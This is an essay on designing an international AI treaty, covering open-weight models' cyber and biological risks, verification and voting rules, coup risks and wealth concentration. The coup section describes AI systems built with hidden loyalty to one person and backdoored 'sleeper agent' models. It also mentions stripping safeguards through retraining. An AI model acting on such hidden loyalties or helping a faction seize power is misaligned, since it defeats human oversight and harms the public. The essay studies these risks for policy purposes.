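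The gap also varies by skill. In a November test by the Israeli company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed commercial models tested. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that these figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan. Open-weight models do worse on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. But at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on Irregular's suite of long attacks, according to the firm's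 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models still lag by the four to seven months that AISI estimated, one with similar cyber abilities could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. The lag may not hold, since AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of 2026.

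A halt to training would therefore help against misuse by stopping open-weight developers from catching up, but it would leave them at the level they had reached when it took effect. If a treaty came into force at the end of 2028 and the lag stayed the same, published models would by then match the best closed models of mid-2028. They would probably be far more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

### What a treaty could require

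Governments could require developers to submit each new model, with its safeguards off, for independent testing before release. This would catch a dangerous ability while the developer can still hold the model back. It would miss abilities that users bring out later with better software, and it wouldn't address stolen models or those already published. Someone must also have the power to block a release. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 around its launch on 16 July, and its parameters were due to be published by the 27th, but neither agency had authority over its Chinese developer. Only a few states have leading developers, but all of those states would have to take part.

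With tiered access, a developer can offer a model's most dangerous abilities only to verified users, such as security teams, and give everyone else a restricted version. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Tiered access gives defenders a head start and stops casual attackers, but not those who steal a verified account, trick the model or steal its parameters. A country can require tiered access of its own companies without a treaty, but then the company or its government decides who counts as a defender, and a hospital in Nigeria may wait longer than an American bank. A treaty could reserve access for hospitals and utilities in every member state.

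Developers of open-weight models can limit access by tier only until they publish the weights. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners in August, and the model was openly available by the end of October.

The parties could ban the publication of a model's parameters if tests show that it exceeds a set level of danger, or delay publication for, say, a year while defenders prepare. No other measure addresses the fact that nobody can take a published model back. But it would also hurt legitimate users, because hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to a company, and researchers need the parameters for some safety work. A narrower rule may be possible in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the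 training data of small models, which then resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, though a user could still paste the missing information into a question. Any limit on publication must cover every state with a capable developer, since one company can supply the whole world. It depends above all on China, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Screening DNA orders targets a later step in making a weapon. Firms that make DNA on request compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. It misses people who have their own synthesis machine, split an order among several firms, or start from a natural sample. AI can also redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles anything on the list, so the screening software needs constant updates. Nearly every country with a supplier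 has to join, because a buyer needs only one firm that doesn't screen. Members could refuse to trade with such firms, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade ozone-depleting gases with countries outside it.

Incident reporting can prevent repeats of an attack, though not the first one. If a utility reports that an AI agent entered its control systems through an unknown flaw, other utilities can close the same flaw within hours. Any group of states can start a reporting system, and it becomes more useful as more states join. But governments and companies hide embarrassing incidents, as China did with SARS in early 2003, so a treaty could offer confidentiality and technical help to those who report quickly.

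Countries can build shared defences without anyone's permission. Haigh tells organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, take offline any old systems they can't maintain, and practise recovering from an attack. He concedes that none of this is new, so the problem is that organisations haven't done it. Since countries run much of the same software, a fix made in one country can protect every other country that installs it. Equivalent defences in biology include vaccines, stockpiles of good masks, and testing sewage for new pathogens. A treaty could pay for all this in countries that can't afford it, which would also give them a reason to join.

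### Restriction or resilience

Several of these measures restrict who can get powerful AI, while others make society harder to hurt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely on the second kind. They call this resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and contrast it with nonproliferation, policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

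Critics of nonproliferation, which would let only a few companies offer strong AI models, first object that it won't last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training is getting cheaper, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules. The critics also think nonproliferation would make the world more fragile. Thousands of applications would depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as shared flaws let computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be unprepared when a model leaked. Having fewer companies would concentrate the market, and only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

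They apply this to both kinds of grave misuse. They argue that information about bioweapons was online before chatbots, so existing defences, such as control of dangerous materials, will work against AI-assisted attackers too. In cyber security, tools that find flaws automatically have tended to help defenders, who can run them on their own code before an attacker does.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that tests before release and early access for defenders could give defenders more time. But they estimate that restriction would add a few months at most, and they object that it burdens companies and the public because of what a few criminals might do. They also admit that governments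 have been bad at resilience, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a few companies is easier.

Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience will be enough. They expect AI to lead to some attacks that are cheap to carry out and "infeasibly difficult to defend against", possibly including biological weapons. They also expect a period when attackers have capable AI and much of the repair work is still undone, even if defenders can eventually secure all critical computer systems.

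The two sides are partly discussing different restrictions. A few months is a fair estimate of the delay if one country acts alone, and AISI's figures support it, but the delay is that short because other developers keep training. A global halt would stop them too, so the delay could last years, although better algorithms would shorten it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This is true of running a published model, which takes a few chips, but much less true of training a new frontier model.

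A halt would also affect cyber defence and biological defence differently. If attackers' models stopped improving while defenders kept fixing the software flaws those models can find, most well-maintained systems should become safer every year. The human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed in this way. Each new virus may need a new vaccine, and the first Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Public health bodies now aim for 100 days, but an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time if nothing slowed it.

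### Evidence that would decide it

For cyber, whether to ban publishing a model's parameters depends on whether the worst-defended critical systems can be made safe in the months before attackers get the same model. AISI could run Zero Energy again with a human security team on duty and an equally capable AI helping it. Regulators could measure how long hospitals and utilities take to repair a serious flaw. If most manage it in days and attackers rarely beat the defended range, early access and shared defences are enough, and a ban would do more harm than good. If repairs take a year, as they may where hospitals depend on equipment that the maker no longer supports, a lag of four to seven months is too short and the case for restricting publication is strong.

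Real attacks will also provide evidence. Open-weight models are now approaching the abilities that alarmed governments in the spring of 2026. If losses from cyberattacks rise sharply after these models reach those abilities, and keep rising once defenders have adopted the same tools, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. This is a tolerable way to learn, since most cyberattacks do limited damage and victims can recover.

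In biology, the first clear evidence of misuse could be a pandemic, so researchers would have to test for the risk in advance, using harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. They could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models, with safeguards off, and include people who already have some laboratory training. They would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in the original trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Testers could also try to buy disguised fragments of dangerous sequences from DNA suppliers around the world.

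If trained people did no better with the models than without them, and suppliers caught nearly all the test orders, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that controls on materials are enough. If the models helped substantially and many orders got through, governments would have to restrict the models' biological abilities at least until screening improved. Until someone does this research, an unnecessary restriction is by far the less serious mistake. It would slow some useful research, but a government could lift it later, whereas nobody can recall a published model that turns out to help people make a contagious weapon.

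## Who controls the treaty and the AI it permits

A treaty that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists still leaves those models with governments and a few companies, and somebody there could use them to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how this could happen even in an established democracy. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to turn up. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did the soldiers' work, coup leaders would no longer need soldiers to cooperate.

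### Taking power with fewer people

A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief. Nobody settles which takes priority, so when the two conflict, some robots carry out illegal orders, even if the people who bought them never planned a coup.

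An AI system's loyalty could also be hidden. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems. He could tell them to build the next generation so that it secretly serves him. That generation would design its successors to serve him too, and eventually some of them would run military equipment. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger makes them act differently. Auditors may struggle to find a hidden loyalty if the company is far ahead of them technically.

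A plotter wouldn't need disloyal machines if he alone could use the strongest systems to plan strategy, hack networks or design weapons. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. A small group that could take over part of a robot force might therefore be able to carry out a coup.

The paper said in April 2025 that all of this would take AI far more capable than any that existed then. AI has become much better at hacking since, as the British tests of GPT-6 Astra show, but machines that could replace an infantry division or a ministry still don't exist. A small group with sole use of the best hacking model is therefore a nearer danger than a robot army. Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning about incentives and on laboratory demonstrations.

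### What a treaty takes away and what it adds

MIRI's cap would deny coup plotters most of what they need. Forethought's coup scenarios involve AI that is better than top human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and under the cap nobody could legally train a new general-purpose system of that kind. Plan A would allow systems at about the level of the best experts by the mid-2030s, so it has to stop people from using them for a coup.

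A treaty gives new powers to whoever controls it. Under MIRI's draft, nearly all large groups of AI chips would sit in declared facilities, and the verification methods could include remote switches. The Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could use these switches to disable chips whose use inspectors can't verify. The draft's technical body would have to give both governments everything it learns. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and both governments would learn about the project.

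A freeze would also preserve the lead of whoever holds the best models when it begins. Rivals couldn't train equally capable ones, and the draft gives parties no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. A government with a strong private model could therefore keep exclusive use of it for as long as the freeze lasts.

Licensing raises a similar problem. If only a few companies have permission to offer advanced AI, a minister who can withdraw that permission can also ask them for favours, such as a version that will write propaganda. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Advocates of a ban believe they do need one, but they have to explain who will restrain the people in charge of it.

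### MIRI's answer to the charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their proposed agreement, including central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. They expect that a private company, perhaps with government help, will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If it works as intended, one to ten people might control it and have more economic and military power than anyone could check. In their view, a treaty would prevent this and give governments time to set up better institutions.

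The reply assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence and can control it, but the main argument for the ban is that nobody knows how to control one. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a treaty there is an 80% chance of someone building superintelligence, and that half of those able to control it would use it to make themselves dictators. The risk of such a dictatorship is then 4% if the builder has a 10% chance of being able to control it, and 28% if that chance is 70%.

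A treaty with a 10% risk of producing a tyranny would then look worse than no treaty on this count to someone who expects control to fail, and much better to someone who expects it to succeed. So the reply should persuade optimists about AI safety most, though they have the least reason to want a ban. Pessimists can argue more simply that everyone may die without a treaty. The calculation also leaves out coups with weaker AI and coups by people who wrongly believe their AI is loyal. Including these would make the world without a treaty look more dangerous.

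MIRI's answer deals less with what governments might do to their own citizens. The draft treaty limits training, but a member government could use existing models to censor the press or identify opponents and still comply fully. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority and transparency, but these are meant for the powers that enforce the treaty.

The article on whistleblowers comes closest to giving citizens rights against their own government. It bars retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels contracts that would silence them, and directs members to offer asylum. But it covers only violations of the treaty and activities that seriously risk human extinction, so it would not protect an official who revealed that a ministry was using AI to rig an election.

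### Who can block, loosen or capture

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) distinguishes how an organisation distributes votes from how many votes a proposal needs to pass. A treaty's drafters also have to decide what happens when members can't agree. If inspections go ahead unless members vote against them, a single state that suspects a violation can start one. Requiring everyone's approval would instead let any state with something to hide block an inspection.

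The table compares five designs, including the Baruch Plan of 1946 and Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members had votes of different weights.

| Design | Who can stop an inspection | Who can loosen a limit | Easiest way to capture the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's council | Either the United States or China, even if it is the one accused | Both of them together | A private bargain between the two |
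| Baruch Plan | No single state, through a veto | The authority's governing body | Winning over a majority of that body |
| Coalition's elected assembly | Depends on the rules the assembly writes | Also depends on those rules | A bloc of rich and populous states |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | At the shared data centres, no single state; elsewhere, the host can refuse and lose access to AI | The central body, unless about 30% of members object | Controlling its executive in the early years |
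| Intelsat-style voting | At least four members with more than a third of the votes | At least four members with two thirds of the votes, or all members but three | Owning the most chips, if these determine votes |

### An accused member of MIRI's council

Suppose China has evidence of a hidden American data centre and requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under Article X of MIRI's draft, the Executive Council must approve the visit by consensus, and under Article III, a proposal fails if the members can't agree on it. Neither article excludes an accused member from the decision, so the United States could block the inspection of its own site. Even if it agreed to the visit, it could object to particular inspectors, because the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the team.

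This differs sharply from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The United States, Russia and China accepted this rule. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether the rule would work in a dispute between great powers.

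The veto on inspections matters less at declared data centres, where inspectors would always be present. The United States and China would also keep watching each other with satellites and spies, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. But the right to block inspections could make an attack, such as sabotage, more likely, because the draft lets a member use force on credible evidence without asking the council first.

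The United States and China could each have the right to inspect the other 20 times a year, and an independent panel could handle requests from everyone else. This would work better than excluding the accused from the decision, which in a council of two would leave the accuser to decide alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a similar right. Each could make a fixed number of short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, which the other couldn't refuse. MIRI's draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any country.

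Those other members have little say under the current draft. If Brazil suspected an American project, it would need approval from both the United States and China. The two countries could also agree to protect each other's allies. Only they can amend the treaty. The other members may send recommendations, attend a review conference every three years and, if the council picks them, join its discussions without a vote.

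Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and they leave open which states might join the council later. The arrangement stops either superpower from raising the training cap alone, but nobody could stop the two from raising it together. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.

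Taiwan would have less say than any other important participant. It makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues hope it would accept inspections and declare itself bound by the agreement's principles without formally joining. Taiwan does this for nuclear energy, but its chip factories matter more to the world than its nuclear plants ever did. Taiwan would be accepting limits on its main industry from a council that includes China, which claims the island.

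### The veto in 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier working for President Harry Truman, presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of nuclear energy. An international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mining, and have wide rights to inspect. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Guerreschi's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* (2024) says the plan amounted to a federal and democratic world government. This goes too far, since Baruch wanted to lift the veto only for atomic violations, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

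The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory first and trust Washington to disarm later. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls, and he refused to give up the veto. The United States could count on most votes in the UN at the time, so a body without vetoes would usually have done what Washington wanted. Joseph Stalin was also already trying to build a bomb. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the plan's main points in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

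Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought that promising certain punishment added nothing to it and would put the Soviet Union off. A majority vote probably could not have punished a great power without a war. A state gives up less by accepting inspections than by accepting punishment, and great powers will sometimes give up a veto over inspections, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty could therefore remove the veto on inspections even if the superpowers insist on keeping one over sanctions.

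### An assembly of states

Guerreschi blames the failure on the need for every permanent member to agree. He proposes an elected assembly modelled on the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. As few as seven states would agree on the assembly's mandate and election rules, then invite the rest. The United States and China could join only if both did. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, also from his website, suggests making the charter binding once 65% of participating states ratify it. The two superpowers would have the same voting power as other states or moderately more.

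*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes that votes should at first depend on population and GDP. If both counted equally, China would have about 17% of the world's votes. The United States, with roughly 4% of the people and 26% of the output, would have about 15%. The other countries could therefore reach a 65% majority without either of them. This would appeal to smaller states, but neither superpower is likely to join unless it already expects to like the result. Giving China and the United States more votes would make them more likely to join, but it would also make the assembly more like MIRI's council.

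The American precedent doesn't solve this problem either. The Constitution took effect after nine of the thirteen states ratified it, but bound only those that did. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790 and joined only after the Senate voted to cut off its trade. A few dozen countries could not put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, gave a good reason for including every state. He argued that states without a full part in writing such strict rules would refuse to obey them. He also said the world couldn't rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, but a year later his group was trying to persuade Trump to lead one with China. He lists Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the people he hopes will champion the idea. Trump may well listen to them,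 but at least two run companies that the treaty would have to restrain.

### Weighted votes and shared switches

Intelsat eventually gave its most powerful member a large vote without letting it block proposals alone. At first the United States held 61% of the votes, and nothing important could pass without it. From 1973, a member's votes depended on its investment in the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40%. A proposal passed if at least four board members with two thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three board members did, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% of the votes therefore needed three allies to block a proposal.

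The same formula would stop a lone superpower from blocking an inspection, but it would suit AI less well than it suited Intelsat, where losing a vote meant losing money. A country that lost a vote on AI limits might fear for its survival. Countries would also have a reason to build more chips if votes depended on how many they owned. Weighted voting seems best suited to allies who trust each other somewhat. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* examines such a group, a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would jointly oversee building AI as capable as people at all economically useful work. More governments would watch the project's leaders than in a purely American project, but China would not be a member.

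The Multi-Sovereign strategy gives more power to smaller countries. A central body would hold most of the world's advanced chips, but any group of about 30% of member states could switch off its data centres. With 40 members and one vote each, that would be twelve states. Twelve states could therefore stop the central body from loosening a limit. They could also use an unrelated quarrel as a reason to threaten a shutdown that would cut off hospitals and banks.

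The central body would be worth capturing because it would control both the chips and the best AI. In its early years it would have a strong executive, modelled on the one that ran Europe's coal and steel industries from 1952. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and the strongest states could bomb the data centres as a last resort. The shared switches would help only while the data centres' operators left them connected.

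### Plan A and the missing procedure

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as the least bad plan it knows of. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other country could check what they were doing, so there would be no single world regulator. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, compares this to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other kept in constant touch about supplies and battle plans. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to work together in the same way, rather than part ways after signing a treaty.

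*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan lacks procedures for settling disputes between the American and Chinese governments. In the plan's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. If they had failed, each side could have wrecked the other's AI data centres, but would have lost its own. The paper argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and that neither country would accept a rule that let somebody else outvote it.

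A co-author of the plan replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but thought that openness combined with mutual threats would still improve on the present. The critic answered that no leader would put the economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would end. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Signs of danger from AI would be much less clear because experts would disagree about them, and a country that depended less on AI chips might gain by starting the destruction.

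The critic is right about the missing rules. Kokotajlo's wartime comparison shows that rivals can work together every day without trusting each other, but the allies were fighting a common enemy. Within two years of its defeat, they had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan. Plan A needs at least a rule that applies during a dispute. For example, a new training method could stay off-limits until both governments had approved it. This would let each government hold up the other's progress, but it would prevent either from going ahead alone.

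Another commenter doubted that any such plan could spread power, because for every version that protects citizens, the governments in charge could choose a similar one without the protection. The author replied that several governments, some of them democratic, are much less dangerous than one global dictator. The rivalry between the US and China gives each government a reason to limit the other's power, but not to protect its own citizens.

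### Making secret use harder

Plan A's main protection for citizens is openness about research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that companies should publish how they train their AI, including exactly which values they put into it, while keeping customers' conversations private. Outsiders could then look for signs that a model serves one person. Publication would also help other companies and countries catch up, so no president or chief executive would have the only strong AI. Without this openness, only the company and perhaps its government would know what its systems had learned to do.

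Publishing how a model was trained doesn't prove that a ministry or an army uses that model. Somebody could retrain a copy afterwards to favour one leader. Like removing a model's refusals, this could take too little computing to be monitored under MIRI's draft. Auditors would therefore have to examine the model in use. They could compare its digital fingerprint with the approved version's, which would reveal a change without showing what anyone had asked the model.

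Armies will resist such checks because they keep their systems secret. MIRI's draft allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, but a hidden loyalty would do the most harm in a military system. Forethought suggests measures that need no foreign inspectors. A government could buy its military AI from several independent companies, so that one corrupt supplier couldn't control all of it. A legislature could hire its own experts to question the executive. The first measure would work only if the leader couldn't choose all the suppliers, and the second only if the legislature were independent.

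Openness about training also does not show how people use a model. A model with no hidden loyalty could still help the police find critics of the government if its published rules allowed this. A treaty could require governments to keep records of their important uses of AI and let courts or auditors read them. These records would not need to include private citizens' conversations.

### Checks for any draft

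Exemptions, emergency orders and failure to enforce can loosen a treaty's limits just as amendments can, so checking whether any single actor can loosen a limit means checking all four. Under MIRI's training cap, neither superpower can push through an exemption or a lasting emergency change alone. But each can block inspections of its own hidden sites, so each could in practice exempt itself. A treaty prevents this only if the accused party can't stop the inspection.

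Who can use the AI that remains legal also matters. MIRI's draft leaves today's published models in circulation, but a government can keep a stronger private one. Plan A does better here because it calls for many companies and countries to reach the same level. Wide access can conflict with keeping hacking tools away from criminals. One compromise is to give the most dangerous abilities to several groups that don't answer to the same person, such as hospitals, opposition-led regions and the security teams of rival companies. Giving those abilities only to the executive would do little to prevent a coup.

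Finally, MIRI's draft should limit how governments may use AI at home. Forethought proposes that government AI shouldn't serve partisan interests and that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. The draft contains neither rule. China is very unlikely to accept the first, because its army answers to the ruling party. Democracies could still adopt that rule among themselves.

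The rule on military command may have a better chance, since the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But human control does not protect against a coup if the person in control is planning it. A stronger rule would require approval from two officials in separate chains of command, much as American missile crews need two officers to launch.

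## Limiting concentration of wealth

Even if no government or company could use AI to seize power, a few people could still end up receiving most of the income from AI. The condition on wealth covers both the gap between countries and the gap between people who own companies, chips and land and people who live on their wages. One gap can narrow while the other widens. If a Kenyan billionaire built a data centre whose AI replaced thousands of office workers in Nairobi, Kenya's average income might move closer to America's while inequality within Kenya grew.

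One can measure the gap between countries by comparing each country's share of world income, or of AI computing capacity, with its share of world population. The usual measure of the split between owners and workers is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages and benefits, which is around 60% in rich countries. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the stock held by households, so when profits grow at the expense of wages, most of the gain goes to them.

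### Who has the chips and the revenue

The United States dominates AI computing on every measure, but China's share depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* counts the chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts those owned by Chinese companies. An older estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, covers only large clusters.

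| Measure | United States | China | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing capacity | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 |
| Ownership of AI computing capacity | 71% (the five companies alone) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 |
| Performance of large clusters | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 |

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts worldwide. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts the European Union's share at about 5%.

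The United States has roughly 30 times as much AI computing capacity per person as China. The rest of the world, nearly four-fifths of humanity, has 18% of the total. Economists often summarise such gaps with the Theil index, which splits exactly into a part between countries and a part within them. The part between countries is the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over all countries, where *s* is a country's share of income and *p* its share of population. It is zero if every country's share of income equals its share of population. If the world is divided into the United States, China and everyone else, this part is about 0.3 for GDP and 1.7 for AI computing capacity. Capacity isn't the same as wealth, since a French company can rent American chips, but the rent goes to the chips' owner.

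The two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have a combined revenue of about $131 billion a year. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's at $81 billion at the end of October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion. Both figures are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter sales of about $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. The OpenAI number came from an unnamed person, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The firmest figure is Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was only $4.6 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO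 filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026), since American rules require audited annual accounts in a share prospectus. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Much of the wealth created so far depends on profits that investors expect later. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, yet The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values the seven founders' combined stake of about 10% at roughly $150 billion. Amazon owns nearly 15% and Google around 13%, so two of the companies with the most chips together own more than a quarter of a leading developer.

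### Why automation may favour owners

An employer won't pay a person much more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. For two centuries this didn't ruin workers, because machines took over some tasks and left others that only people could do. When tractors replaced farm labourers, food became cheaper and people spent the savings on things that still needed workers. The argument that AI will break this pattern depends on full automation, in which machines can do every task, including any new ones.

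In a textbook model, AI that can replace human workers shifts most income to the owners of capital. Suppose output is *K*^0.4 × (*L* + *M*)^0.6, where *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment, *L* is the number of human workers and *M* is the number of AI workers. Before AI, wages make up 60% of income. Companies then add nine AI workers for every human, each a perfect substitute for a person, and the rest of the capital grows tenfold to match. Output grows tenfold too. Each person still earns the same wage, but people are now only a tenth of the workforce, so wages fall to 6% of income and owners get the other 94%. If the rest of the capital didn't grow, each person's wage would also fall by about 60%, because ten times as many workers would share the same buildings and equipment.

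Full automation may never come. If even a few necessary tasks still need people, those tasks limit how much the economy can produce, and the people who do them can earn high wages. Customers may also want a human nurse or priest when a machine could do the job. But in a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise for a long time while automation is incomplete and then collapse. Wages have held up so far, but they could still fall.

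Another objection is that a small share of a much larger economy can still buy a lot. If AI makes housing, medicine and transport very cheap, workers could live better on 6% of total income than they do now on 60%. That would address poverty but not the concentration of wealth. Cheaper goods also help only people who have some income, and in a fully automated economy many might be unable to find work that pays a living wage.

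The argument about labour and capital doesn't depend on AI companies making large profits. Competition could keep their profits low, and OpenAI has cut prices sharply this year, which benefits its customers. The income could then go to whoever owns the things that remain scarce, such as chips, electricity and land.

Governments could tax income from capital and distribute it. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* gives a reason to doubt they would continue. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike. If robots did the work, strikes would not disrupt production. Citizens could instead own capital themselves, perhaps with switches that would give them some of the leverage strikes once did. This is safer than a benefit that parliament can cancel, though a government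 that no longer needs its citizens could also confiscate their shares.

### A cap can protect wages or monopolies

How much paid work survives depends on how capable a treaty lets AI become. MIRI's draft would stop new general-purpose models at a level where most jobs still need people, although companies would keep finding uses for existing models. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did over twenty years. His Plan A pauses AI at the level of top experts, and in its scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Someone whose main concern is wages should therefore prefer MIRI's cap, at least in countries that don't depend on AI to make up for a shortage of doctors and teachers.

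A cap on new chips would also make chips scarcer, so their owners could charge more. The five big American companies own about 12 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a treaty limited new chips so tightly that the rent for each rose by $2 an hour (an invented figure). If the companies kept their chips busy 60% of the time, they would collect an extra $128 billion a year without inventing or building anything. That is about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic now take in together.

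Licences can enrich their holders for decades. In 1937 New York limited the number of taxis and sold the permits for $10 each. By 2014 a permit cost more than $1 million. Owners got that gain, while drivers who rented a permit paid for it out of their fares. The price collapsed once Uber and similar companies could offer rides without a permit. An AI treaty's inspectors would be there to stop anyone from getting around it, and an AI licence would stay valuable for as long as they succeeded.

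Safety rules can protect existing companies from competition even if anyone may apply for a licence. Audits and security costing $100 million a year would equal about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but twice the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. Existing companies also know how to write standards that suit them. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create their own standards body, without governments or the Global South. If a treaty adopted that body's standards, companies from poorer countries would have to meet requirements their competitors had written.

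Published models also affect how large the monopoly profits would be. MIRI's draft leaves these models in circulation, so a company couldn't charge much for a closed model that was only a few months ahead. But a ban on publishing dangerous models would remove some of that competition. Under Plan A, companies have to publish their research, and Kokotajlo expects rivals to catch up until AI is an ordinary commodity. The plan does limit the number of chips, so the profits might then move from AI companies to chip owners.

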